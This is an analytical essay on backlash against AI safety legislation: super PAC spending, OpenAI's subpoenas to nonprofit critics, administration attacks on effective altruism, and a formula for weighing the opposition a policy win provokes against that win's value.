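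New York's bill is the strongest evidence against the theory of inoculation. Even the version that Leading the Future attacked was milder than SB 1047, yet its sponsor became the super PAC's first target. California had already enacted a light law without disaster, and investors still spent millions over a similar one. But this evidence is weaker than it first appears. SB 53 was not yet in force when the attack on Bores began, so nobody could have learned from experience that it was harmless, and the text then on Hochul's desk still required outside review.

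The bills also came at different times, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of strictness. Investors had no AI super PAC in 2024, so the absence of one from the fight over SB 1047 does not mean they opposed the bill less strongly. Organizations built between the two fights probably explain more of the difference than the contents of the bills do.

If early wins provoke opposition, the hardest fact to explain is that leading developers accepted these laws. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, but less than two years later it endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires the outside audits that SB 1047 would have imposed. If each new law had increased the companies' opposition, we would expect them to have fought the Illinois bill hardest.

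OpenAI's change has several possible explanations. Weaker bills are easier to accept, which accounts for SB 53 and the final RAISE Act but not for Illinois. Companies may also have found the rules easy to follow because they were already doing most of what the laws required. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before any state required it. OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to its experience with these laws, such as its plan to go public. Finally, the company may have been repeating the House of Lords strategy, supporting state laws in the hope that Congress would copy them and then bar anything stricter.

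Inoculation in the strict sense can explain only part of this, since California's law had been in force for only about half a year when OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. But by then the companies had learned from repeated legislation what a frontier safety law would require of them. The evidence fits the view that modest laws reduced resistance among the developers they bound but did little to reassure investors who feared any regulation of this kind. So far, developers' support has mattered more for passing state laws, while investors' money has mattered more in elections and in the campaign for preemption.

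### Quiet lawmaking or a public movement

If laws last because people stop paying attention, advocates might do best to avoid attention from the start. Legislators cooperate most easily on issues the public is not following, according to an idea Washington insiders call "Secret Congress." AI safety advocates worked largely out of public view for years, through experts, staff and private meetings.

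By 2025 some AI safety advocates had concluded that this approach was failing and that they needed a mass movement. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argued against building one. Movements hold together around simple demands, he wrote, but useful AI safety policy keeps changing with the technology. A campaign built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, for example, would already be obsolete. Road safety campaigners can point to death counts when they move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe that way, so a movement's leaders would struggle to explain why its demands had changed.

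Leicht also expected other causes to take over. Most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and politicians can please them with laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk. Paid organizing could also discredit existing support. He thinks 99 senators voted against the freeze on state AI laws partly because they believed the opposition was spontaneous. If opponents could trace it to safety donors, the same calls and letters would count for less.

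Leicht preferred groups that speak for one constituency, such as young people, artists or workers in a single trade. His model was Encode, the youth organization that co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53.

Other advocates think the quiet approach left them exposed. Transformer argues that working behind closed doors left a vacuum that lobbyists, populists and a few violent individuals have filled. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First called Leicht's position a kind of "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will pass something on AI and that the organized groups that turn up will decide what is in it. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants advocates to join people who are worried about their children or a nearby data center, and to reach extinction risk by "side roads". A 2025 poll ranked existential risk last among the public's concerns about AI, so a movement devoted to it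 alone would be small. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

Leicht conceded to Transformer that he had no solution to the huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else. His warning about association with extremists looks better in hindsight. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026, a man who had posted on the Discord server of PauseAI, a protest group, was arrested over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house. PauseAI condemned the attack, but opponents can still cite it against advocates who have never attended a protest.

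Events in 2026 partly support both sides. Voters expressed their anger about AI most clearly in ballot measures against data centers, which have little to do with testing models, as Leicht would have predicted. Small organizations and a few legislators got the state safety laws passed without a mass movement behind them. But quiet lawmaking works only on issues that few people notice, and many people now notice AI, so McCoy is probably right that staying out of public politics lets other people define the subject.

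*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* proposes a compromise in which advocates do whatever politics their goal requires, such as seeking licensing rules and treaties, and keep quiet in public about everything else. It argues that climate campaigners started with a universal message but took up other left-wing causes, which confirmed what their opponents had been telling Republicans. It recommends that safety organizations stay strictly nonpartisan and work deliberately to win supporters in both parties.

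Some readers replied that the left is the natural ally because it already wants to restrain AI companies. The author answered that much of the left thinks AI does not work, which is a poor basis for an alliance against AI that works too well, and that Republicans would hold the presidency until at least 2028. Message discipline takes little effort and seems like sound advice for a movement that needs votes from both parties, but it can't prevent hostile labels, such as the White House calling the RAISE Act "woke".

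## Costs of backlash other than repeal

The White House called the RAISE Act "woke", but that did not change the law's text. Backlash can leave a rule in place and still harm the people who argued for it, the methods it relied on, or unrelated work. A list of repealed laws would not include this damage. Most of it is hard to measure, so both sides can exaggerate or dismiss it.

### Gun research after 1996

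American research on gun violence is the best-documented precedent. In 1993 Congress passed the Brady Act, which requires background checks on people who buy guns from licensed dealers, and in 1994 it banned many semi-automatic weapons. Meanwhile, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was funding research on gun injuries, including a study in which Arthur Kellermann and colleagues found that keeping a gun at home was associated with nearly three times the risk of being killed there. The National Rifle Association considered this work advocacy and wanted Congress to close the CDC's injury center.

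In 1996 Congress, which Republicans had won in 1994, passed an amendment named after Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas that barred the CDC's injury center from spending money to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress also cut the CDC's budget by $2.6 million, the amount it had spent on firearm research the year before. The amendment did not forbid research, but officials could not know which findings a hostile legislator would call advocacy. After the matching cut, they knew a wrong guess might cost them funding, so they all but stopped the research. Mayors Against Illegal Guns, which campaigned for stricter gun laws, calculated that the CDC's funding for this research had fallen 96 percent by 2012, to about $100,000 a year.

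In 2017, David Stark and Nigam Shah estimated the funding shortfall by using the number of deaths from each leading cause to predict how much federal research money it would attract. Between 2004 and 2015, gun violence research received $22 million, 1.6 percent of the $1.4 billion they predicted. Dickey came to regret the amendment and in 2012 called for the research to resume. Congress clarified in 2018 that the CDC could study gun violence. In December 2019, 23 years after the amendment passed, it provided $25 million, split between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health.

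The Brady Act remained in force throughout, so a count of repeals would miss the loss. It is less clear how much of the loss was a reaction to the gun laws, because the research findings had also angered the gun lobby.

AI safety has had milder versions of the backlash against gun research. The government's 2025 agreement with the AI Safety Institute's research partners dropped its references to safety. In April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz opened an investigation into whether an AI nonprofit had misused federal money. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, considers the investigation political targeting of groups that want laws like SB 1047. To look for a chilling effect, a researcher could count federal grants for testing and controlling AI models before and after January 2025, and check whether applicants described similar projects in different words. Any chilling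 effect is probably smaller than it was for gun research, because companies and private donors pay for much AI safety work.

### Experts who are no longer neutral

In 2023 a few well-informed people could shape what a head of government thought about AI. Leicht gives the example of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, whose repeated meetings with safety advocates led to the first AI Safety Summit and the British AI Safety Institute. Politicians knew they did not understand the technology, and few people could explain it well. The advocates offered information along with a warning, and politicians who wanted the information usually listened to the warning too.

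Leicht argues that by 2025 politicians no longer wanted experts to teach them about AI, because they had learned some things and thought they knew more than they did. Leicht adds that legislators had stopped treating the experts as neutral because the experts had taken public positions on SB 1047.

Only the second change is a cost of backlash. Politicians would have learned about AI from ChatGPT and the news even without a safety bill, and lobbyists for any cause find it harder to brief someone who already has an opinion.

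Even the second change may come with any serious attempt to make policy. One of Leicht's readers, quoting a historical study, compared it to the 1950s debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who favored a ban relied on their expertise. Edward Teller and other physicists with equal credentials then disputed the ban's value, and the public came to see scientists in general as less objective. The debate over SB 1047 followed the same course, with Hinton and Bengio supporting the bill and Li, Ng and LeCun opposing it. Experts who disagree about a costly rule will do so in public, whether or not anyone funds a campaign. The test ban advocates still got a treaty in 1963, though it allowed underground tests.

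The attacks of 2026 went beyond disputing experts' arguments and treated the experts as members of a hostile group. Senior administration figures began to attack effective altruism in mid-September (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold 2026) described the administration as casting the movement as the enemy. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Forlini 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

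*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the student-run *Stanford Review*, presented the calls for a slowdown as a premeditated effort by one network of philanthropies, research nonprofits, advocacy groups and political action committees. An accusation like this is hard for a researcher to answer because many people in AI safety do know one another and share donors, though this is true of most small fields and is not evidence of whether their findings are right.

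The officials could draw on plenty of material unrelated to policy. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left, and notes that opponents had circulated some members' views on open borders and gender. The campaign does not seem to have persuaded the public, since hostility to AI apparently grew during it. But the advocates Leicht describes depended on access to a small number of officials, who are the people most likely to follow the administration's lead.

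Nobody has measured how much access to lawmakers people lose by taking a public position on an AI bill, though an experiment could. Researchers could send congressional offices the same two-page briefing on testing AI models and randomly vary one line of the author's biography, so that some offices read that the author had supported SB 1047, others that the author had opposed it, and the rest nothing about the bill. The differences in how many offices replied or asked for a meeting would show how much access is lost, and whether supporters and opponents lose the same amount. A cheaper method would be to check which witnesses from the SB 1047 debate each party has invited to hearings since.

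### Compute thresholds after the veto

SB 1047 covered models based partly on how much computation was used to train them. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom warned that a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

A Democratic governor's criticism of a policy tool can be used against it in later debates. Leicht pointed out that defenders of compute thresholds often admit the thresholds are crude and say that nothing better exists. That is a good reply to people who have already decided to regulate, but it does little against opponents who would be content with no law at all and can now quote the governor.

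SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept the computation threshold anyway, though SB 53 added a revenue cutoff for its main duties. Legislators seem to have meant the cutoff to answer Newsom's objection or the startups' complaints. Revenue is no better a measure of danger than computation, but the cutoff shows small companies that the law is not aimed at them.

Some of Newsom's criticism was also correct. Developers learn to get more from each operation, so a fixed compute threshold corresponds to different capabilities every year, and critics would have raised this problem without the veto. To separate the veto's influence from that of the technical argument, a researcher could record how every frontier AI bill since 2023 decides which models it covers, then search committee reports and hearings for references to the veto. If bills moved away from compute thresholds while few legislators mentioned Newsom,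 the technical argument probably influenced them more than the veto did.

Arguments made against one bill can be reused against others. AI Now argues that the fight over SB 1047 "opened the floodgates for pitting regulation against innovation", and cites a later California bill, SB 813, which would have given developers of certified models some protection from civil suits. AI Now has a reason to blame the safety advocates' bill, because it thinks their concern with existential risk has often drawn attention away from present harms such as discrimination. Industry groups had also been calling regulation bad for innovation long before 2024. It is plausible, though, that Democratic legislators became more willing to repeat the argument, because eight members of Congress made it in a letter.

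Leicht also feared that opponents could blame the safety movement for unpopular clauses in broader AI laws, such as one that drove out a few startups. In 2025 he warned advocates against "poisoned wins", by which he meant supporting broad state AI bills just to have something to show. The administration did group the RAISE Act with Colorado's discrimination law, but safety groups had never given Colorado's law the support they gave SB 1047, so staying away from other people's bills would not have prevented the confusion.

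### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025, while California's legislature was debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, which had co-sponsored the bill and had three full-time employees. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI demanded all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, received similar demands in Oklahoma. He said that answering would have meant listing practically every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

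OpenAI said it was gathering evidence for Elon Musk's lawsuit over its plan to become a for-profit business, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with parties who had a commercial interest against OpenAI, and that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon added that the subpoena was not a separate lawsuit against Encode, that using a sheriff is standard, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only commented on how it fit with other standards. The Decoder also reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was to learn whether the groups' backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors".

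Calvin called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics and said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by October 10 OpenAI had not responded. Calvin also disputed Kwon's account of OpenAI's position on SB 53. During negotiations over the bill, OpenAI had asked Newsom's office to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the main requirements.

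The policy push probably widened OpenAI's subpoena demands on Encode without being the only reason for them. OpenAI seems to have suspected Musk's involvement nearly everywhere. The Decoder reports that it linked another critical group to him partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge told OpenAI to wait before looking further into Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company. That order did not concern the nonprofits, but it shows how broadly OpenAI was searching. The Midas Project had campaigned about the restructuring, so OpenAI probably would have subpoenaed some critics even without SB 53. But a search for Musk's money does not obviously require one side's messages about a state bill.

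Even some OpenAI staff thought the company had gone too far. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

The subpoenas hurt their targets more through lost time and stress than through any legal penalty. If Calvin spent two weeks answering his, Encode lost a third of its full-time staff for that time, during some of the bill's last weeks. The San Francisco Standard reported the subpoenas in September, but Calvin avoided going into detail until Newsom had signed SB 53, because he did not want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston later said that insurance brokers had refused to cover the Midas Project after the news coverage, according to Futurism. A small nonprofit that cannot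 buy insurance may struggle to keep a board or publish criticism of a large company.

These costs are easier to measure than most because legal fees, staff hours, insurance quotes and lost donations all leave records. Researchers could compare the subpoenaed groups with similar nonprofits that OpenAI left alone. Groups that saw what happened to Encode and stayed out of the next fight are harder to count. Encode itself stayed active. The Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin* announced a talk by him in April 2026 on SB 53, the RAISE Act and the campaign against preemption.

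### Anthropic and the administration

A company that supports a safety law can lose favor with officials who oppose such laws. This can hurt the company because the federal government buys AI, controls its export and can sue its makers. The clearest case is David Sacks's attack on Anthropic two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, in which Sacks complained about state regulation, among other things.

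The later attacks are harder to link to any law. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, September 24, 2026) reported an effort by Trump's allies to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". The most immediate trigger was the public warnings about AI that Amodei and Sam Altman had given the week before, which had led Trump to reject the idea of an international slowdown. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission", which sounds like a complaint about military uses of AI and has no evident connection to safety plans in California.

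OpenAI is a rough comparison. Altman had given a similar warning, and his company had endorsed Illinois's audit law, which is stricter than SB 53, yet Amodei became the main target. Supporting regulation therefore cannot fully explain why he was singled out. Anthropic had hired former Biden officials and had closer ties to effective altruism, while OpenAI's president had given millions to a pro-Trump super PAC. Any of these differences could matter more than a position on a state bill.

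The public record does not show that officials punished Anthropic for its politics, since the government held back new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Comparing federal contracts, export decisions and investigations across the large developers before and after each endorsed a safety law would give better evidence. Even that evidence would be weak, because there are so few companies and they differ in so many ways. The attacks on Anthropic may still have discouraged other companies from supporting safety bills, but this would be hard to detect because a firm that stays silent to avoid trouble does not say so.

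### Other governments

Most of the leading AI developers are based in California, so politicians elsewhere watched SB 1047. Leicht thought the veto would help opponents of similar laws abroad argue that if the richest AI economy could not afford such a law, a country trying to catch up certainly could not. They could also ask who would enforce a foreign law against a Californian company when California's own governor was unwilling to act. He argued that a signed bill would have given other governments a partner agency, and that if nobody had proposed the bill, California's position would at least have stayed ambiguous.

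Leicht named no government that used the veto in this way. Searching parliamentary debates and official impact assessments for references to SB 1047, and noting which side raised them, would test his claim quite directly.

The AI summits moved away from safety more visibly. In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Six months later in Seoul, companies made safety commitments and a smaller group of governments agreed to cooperate on safety. The February 2025 meeting in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and the next one, in New Delhi a year later, was called the AI Impact Summit.

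The Paris AI summit's turn away from safety began with France, not with American backlash. In a *Lawfare Daily* podcast (Frazier, Givens and colleagues, 2025), Courtney Lang of the technology trade group ITI said that France had wanted from the outset to shift the conversation toward opportunity and to show off its own companies. President Macron used the summit to promote €109 billion of investment in data centers and computing, and the European Commission's president announced €200 billion. Safety remained on the agenda within one of the summit's five themes, global governance. Vance's speech, which came after France had set the agenda, made the turn sharper and more hostile.

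Sixty-one countries signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and Britain did not, apparently for different reasons. British officials complained that the text had too little guidance on global governance and too little on national security. Britain renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute at about that time, but the government kept it running and focused on dangerous models.

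AI Now describes a wider retreat from AI regulation in Europe, where the Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in February 2025. It attributes the retreat to elections that shifted to the right, the growing treatment of AI as a security matter, and pressure from Trump. The first two would have happened without any American safety law. If the policy wins contributed, they did so mainly by helping to make the Trump administration hostile to the word "safety", so they must account for less of the retreat in Europe than of AI safety becoming a partisan issue in the United States.

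### Money and staff

Safety groups that face a super PAC have a reason to build their own, which takes money and people from other work. Bores's supporters spent about $19 million on one primary, roughly twice what Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety by the time of the SB 1047 fight. Campaigns also take up leaders' time. Brad Carson leads a policy group as well as Public First, and the hours he spends on a House race leave him less time to work on the text of a bill.

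The cost to research depends on what the donors would otherwise have done with the money. If a fraction f of it would have gone to research, research lost f times the amount spent. At f = 0.3, the Manhattan race cost research $5.7 million. Nobody knows f. Anthropic might have spent its $20 million on its own business, and some of the employees who gave to Bores may never have considered a research grant.

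American tax law makes political money somewhat more expensive than it looks. Donors can deduct gifts to research charities but not gifts to super PACs. For an individual whose deductions are worth 35 cents on the dollar, $1 million to a super PAC costs as much as this gift to a charity:

$1 million / (1 − 0.35) ≈ $1.54 million.

Researchers could use grant records to check whether donors who began spending on elections in 2025 gave less to research over the next two years than similar donors who did not. They could use job histories to check for a similar shift among staff. If spending on elections and research rose together, as it might in a field where many employees were becoming rich, the diversion of money from research would be small.

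Election spending also makes it harder for researchers to seem neutral. By the time of Wang's article, people worried about AI had funded both political committees and research nonprofits, so the article could list the two together. Safety donors may have been right to respond to Leading the Future, but critics could then accurately cite their election spending.

### What would have happened anyway, and what had eased

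Defenders of the early push can object that most of these costs come with being taken seriously, because any subject that matters attracts lobbyists, lawsuits, hostile journalists and election money. Advocates who had waited until 2027 to propose their first law would have faced the same opposition then, perhaps from a stronger industry. Several of the costs also turned out to be temporary.

| Cost | Would serious debate have brought it anyway? | By late 2026 |
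|---|---|---|
| Loss of neutral standing | Mostly, though SB 1047 gave opponents an early list of names | No easing; attacks grew in September and October |
| Damage to compute thresholds | The technical criticism, yes; the governor's quotable objection, no | Largely eased |
| Subpoenas to nonprofits | Partly, because of the Musk lawsuit | Encode was active again; the Midas Project's insurance problem is harder to trace |
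| Hostility to Anthropic | Partly | Mixed; the company joined the White House accord days after the attack on Amodei |
| Cover for governments abroad | Mostly | Summits had not restored the word "safety", but the EU was applying its rules for the most capable models |
| Money and staff for elections | Mostly, by 2028 | No easing; Leading the Future still had about $20 million |

The objection is strongest for costs that come from public disagreement, such as the loss of neutral standing. It is weaker for costs that depended on a particular bill at a particular time. Newsom would not have written a veto message without SB 1047, and OpenAI could not have asked for Calvin's messages about SB 53 if that bill had not existed. Legislators may also have avoided AI bills for fear of being attacked, and that cost falls somewhere in between.

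Temporary costs can still be large if they come at a bad time. Compute thresholds recovered within a year, a delay that hardly matters over the life of a law. The federal government went about sixteen months without guaranteed early access to new models, and developers released several generations of them in that time. Funding for gun research returned at nearly ten times the old amount, but only 23 years after Congress cut it, which is much of a researcher's career.

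## Weighing backlash against the value of a win

We need a common scale to weigh sixteen months without guaranteed federal access to new models, a watchdog group that can't buy insurance, and $19 million spent on one primary against the value of a law. Most of the quantities are guesses, but a rough formula is still useful because two people who disagree about whether a push was a mistake can use it to find out which guess they disagree about.

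### The estimate

The expected gain from a push is the chance that it succeeds, times the law's value per year, times the number of years it stays in force. Against this we set the damage the opposition does. It may lower the chance of a later, more important law, and it costs the safety side money, staff time and access to officials. Part of the loss comes back through the counter-response. Advocates should answer only for the part of the opposition they provoked, so the provoked share multiplies the whole cost. The net value N is then

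N = q·v·T − s·(d·F + C − R).

| Input | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the push succeeds | 0.5 |
| v | Value of the win in each year it is in force | 10 |
| T | Expected years in force | 4 |
| s | Provoked share of the opposition | 0.3 |
| d | Fall in the chance of a later, larger law because of the opposition | 0.15 |
| F | Value of that later law | 200 |
| C | Other costs of the opposition | 10 |
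| R | Counter-response | 10 |

These values are invented. The unit can be dollars, lives or anything else, as long as v, F, C and R all use it. A later law worth 200 might be a federal one that does five times as much good each year as the win and also lasts four years. With these inputs,

gain: 0.5 × 10 × 4 = 20

cost: 0.3 × (0.15 × 200 + 10 − 10) = 9

N = 20 − 9 = 11.

If the push had provoked all of the opposition (s = 1), the loss would be 30 and the net −10. The push breaks even at s = 20/30, or about 0.67. The safety wins of 2023 to 2025 probably provoked 20 to 50 percent of the AI super PACs' strength, which is below the break-even point. The net can still turn negative if the opposition does more damage to later laws. With d = 0.4 and s back at 0.3, the loss is 24 and the net −4.

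In this example C and R cancel, which leaves a simple test. Let k be the value of the later law divided by the value of the win over its whole life, here 200/40 = 5. The push is worth making if

q > s × d × k = 0.3 × 0.15 × 5 = 0.225.

Much of the disagreement about early AI laws is about the size of k. Someone who thinks that disclosure rules do little, and that federal licensing could prevent a catastrophe, might put k at 100. The right-hand side is then 4.5, and since no probability can exceed 1, no push would be worth making. Someone who expects dangerous systems to arrive before Congress passes anything would put k close to zero, because the later law would come too late to help, and would favor nearly any push. With even odds of success and the other inputs unchanged, a push breaks even when k is about 11.

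### Why a failed push still pays

The chance of success affects only the expected gain, not the backlash. In the example, a successful push is worth 40 − 9 = 31, and a failed one loses 9. Opponents organize while a bill is still moving, as the investors did against SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, and they keep the money they have raised even if the governor vetoes the bill.

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that most advocacy campaigns fail to achieve even their modest goals. Their main example was the campaign for cap-and-trade, which had more than a decade of work, many well-funded groups and several large companies behind it. Its bill never reached the Senate floor, and they warned that the failure might delay climate action by years, if not decades. Congress passed its next major climate law in 2022, twelve years after the bill died,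 though a recession and a Republican House could explain much of the wait.

A failed push can also have benefits that the formula omits. Teles and Schmitt point out that the campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment never changed the Constitution but led to court rulings that achieved much of what its supporters wanted. Advocates may also learn from the failure. Nine days after the veto of SB 1047, Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, advised supporters to tailor their next effort to what the fight had revealed.

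### Four ways to get the sum wrong

Repeal is easy to count twice. Suppose the win would have lasted ten years without backlash but lasts four with it. Setting T to 4 already removes the six lost years from the gain. An analyst who also adds them to the costs, as 0.5 × 10 × 6 = 30, wrongly lowers the net from 11 to 2.

In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, who runs public policy at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes two effects that are easy to confuse in this way. He writes that if one faction adopts an idea as its own, the other side often defines itself against it, and the next administration guts the institutions built around it. Gutting the institutions shortens T, and the other side's hostility raises d. A repeal counts toward d only to the extent that it makes the next law harder to pass, for instance because officials who killed a program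 would be embarrassed to revive it.

A single campaign should be assigned only its own share of the backlash against a whole movement. Suppose the five measures of 2023 to 2025 together had a provoked share of 0.3 and caused damage of 9. An analyst who assigns the full 0.3 to each measure would count total damage of 45. If the measures shared it equally, each would have s = 0.06 and damage of 1.8.

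In practice the shares would be unequal, and they might not add up to the total. If either Biden's order or SB 1047 alone would have brought the investors into politics, only dropping both would have kept them out. So an advocate deciding about one bill may face a much smaller s than a foundation deciding whether to fund the whole movement. Teles and Schmitt recommend that funders judge all their grants together, partly because effects spill over from one issue to another. In their example, school reformers portrayed teachers' unions as powerful and stubborn in the fight over charter schools and performance pay, and this turned into a backlash against all public employee unions, including proposals to end collective bargaining in Wisconsin. A review of everything a foundation had spent on school reform should catch that effect, which an evaluation of any single charter school campaign would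 miss.

Opposition that arrives early is different from opposition that would never have arrived. If a push brings a super PAC into being two years sooner, and we care about the next ten years, then the push is responsible for two of those ten years:

s = 2/10 = 0.2.

Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) treats research grants the same way. It assumes that a grant brings a technology forward, usually by two to seven years, rather than creating something that would never have existed. It would be inconsistent to assume that, without the early win, a law would have passed a few years later but the opposition would never have formed.

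The answer depends heavily on the horizon, though. If only the next three years matter, because dangerous systems will arrive by then, the same two years of extra opposition give s = 2/3. The win's useful life also shrinks to three years, so the gain is 15, the cost is 20 and the net is −5. A shorter horizon favors acting now because it makes a distant federal law less relevant, but it also makes two years of extra opposition more harmful.

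Backlash can be a net benefit, and the last mistake is to assume that it always hurts. When R is larger than the damage, which in the example means above 40, provoking more opposition makes a push more valuable. With R = 50, the part in parentheses is −10, and the net rises to 23.

In the Manhattan primary, $8 million in attacks on Alex Bores brought out $19 million for him, but he lost. R should be the value of what the $19 million achieved. The donors could also have spent that money on something else, so it belongs in C as well. In *The Flood*, written a month after the primary, Leicht doubts that the fight helped. He argues that the money made each race it touched into a race about AI, so congressional leaders encouraged members to take no position on AI at all.

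Leicht also argues that a concentrated effort to gain influence attracts attention and that opponents can counteract it with a fraction of the money, so the opposition grows with the effort. If he is right, an advocate who doubles a campaign's budget can't assume that s, d and C will stay the same. He recommends many separate organizations with different politics, because opponents find it harder to raise money or run ads against a scattered target. His evidence comes from one election cycle. He would also welcome the conflict this approach would cause between safety groups, but other advocates might not.

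### How philanthropic evaluators treat backlash

Foundations and charity evaluators have to make estimates of this kind whenever they fund a policy campaign. Their published calculations usually include a chance of success and a number of years, and sometimes a risk of reversal, but rarely the campaign's effect on its opponents.

GiveWell (2013), which recommends charities based on cost-effectiveness, looked for research on the returns to policy work in general. After asking several experts, including Teles and Schmitt, it concluded that it would not find a systematic study of a large number of philanthropic efforts, and it expected to find case studies at best. It also noted that the largest claims of impact tended to be the hardest to check.

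When evaluators mention opponents, they mostly treat them as an obstacle. In its assessment of a grant for alcohol policy, GiveWell lists likely opposition from the alcohol industry as one of two main reasons to expect slower progress than in other areas of public health regulation. Such opposition lowers q, but an industry that fought off an alcohol tax and then stayed organized to fight the next three health laws would do more harm than a lower q reflects.

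Such estimates can use quite precise chances of success. *Taxing Tobacco* reports that Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, used 27.14 percent for a tobacco tax in Mongolia. Open Philanthropy used 10 percent for a million-dollar campaign in Indonesia and assumed success would bring the tax forward by three years.

Some evaluators also allow for repeal. *Shallow Report on Diabetes Mellitus Type 2* discounts the benefits of a tax on sugary drinks by the probability that a government repeals it. More often, evaluators assume that passing a policy is worth about five years of having it. Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter* argues that 50 to 100 years would suit most issues better. A reader objected that five years is often shorthand for several discounts, such as the chance that a policy's benefits fade. Freitas-Groff accepted that the length of the period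 and the yearly benefit depend on each other, but still thought five years was far too short. He also warned that anyone who expects AI to change society radically should worry more about a law becoming obsolete than about its repeal.

Open Philanthropy has published some of the most detailed examples. One grant paid for a handheld device that detects lead in paint. Open Philanthropy's staff estimated a 50 percent chance that the method would become a reference standard, and that countries with 20 percent of poorer countries' lead burden would adopt it. They gave the device's development 10 percent of the credit for the results, assumed the grant would bring it forward by eight years, and assigned 80 percent of the credit to their own funding. The expected return was about 6,500 times the grant's cost, against a minimum of roughly 2,000. They also gave ranges for the uncertain inputs, and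 the grant stayed above the minimum when any one of them was set to its pessimistic end.

No input in the calculation covers paint makers who might organize against stricter lead rules. The calculation for a group that pressed companies to treat chickens better also leaves out backlash. Staff gave the group 80 percent of the credit for its national victories and made a further deduction for the work of getting companies to keep their promises, but they deducted nothing for producers who might lobby against animal welfare laws in response. There may be good reasons for this, since all the published examples come from programs in health, charitable giving and animal welfare, not AI, and staff separately weigh strategic considerations that the calculation can't easily capture. Those considerations may include backlash, but outsiders cannot see how much weight it gets.

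Between 2013 and 2021, Open Philanthropy gave about $200 million to American criminal justice reform, a subject where organized opposition was certain. According to Nuño's *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, it valued each year of prison avoided at $50,000, required a return of at least 100 times the grant, and then applied discounts for uncertain causation, uncertain implementation and credit shared with others. Nuño's own model adds how many years sooner a reform comes and a 1 to 10 percent chance of success. Neither calculation includes backlash, though Nuño lists "the cost of pushback, such as lobbying for opposite policies" among the things he did not estimate. He thought the more serious omissions were the money the state saves on prisons and the crimes that released prisoners might commit.

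Rethink Priorities, a research organization, comes closer. Its model for comparing causes draws thousands of random samples, and in some of them a project backfires and scores below zero. By default, the model includes a nontrivial chance that a project meant to reduce extinction risk from AI will raise it instead. But this is a general chance that users set by hand, and it does not depend on whether the project is a quiet study or a loud campaign against a rich industry.

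Evaluators who discuss backlash tend to describe it without quantifying it. Universalia's *Pushing for Change* (2021) says that people who plan, fund or evaluate advocacy must take inflamed opposition into account. Teles and Schmitt noted that early victories may mobilize the opposition and make later change harder, and asked funders at least to consider the possibility of reversal. They would probably distrust a formula for weighing backlash, because they saw evaluating advocacy as a craft that depends on judgment and thought the "foggy chains of causality" in politics made single projects nearly impossible to evaluate.

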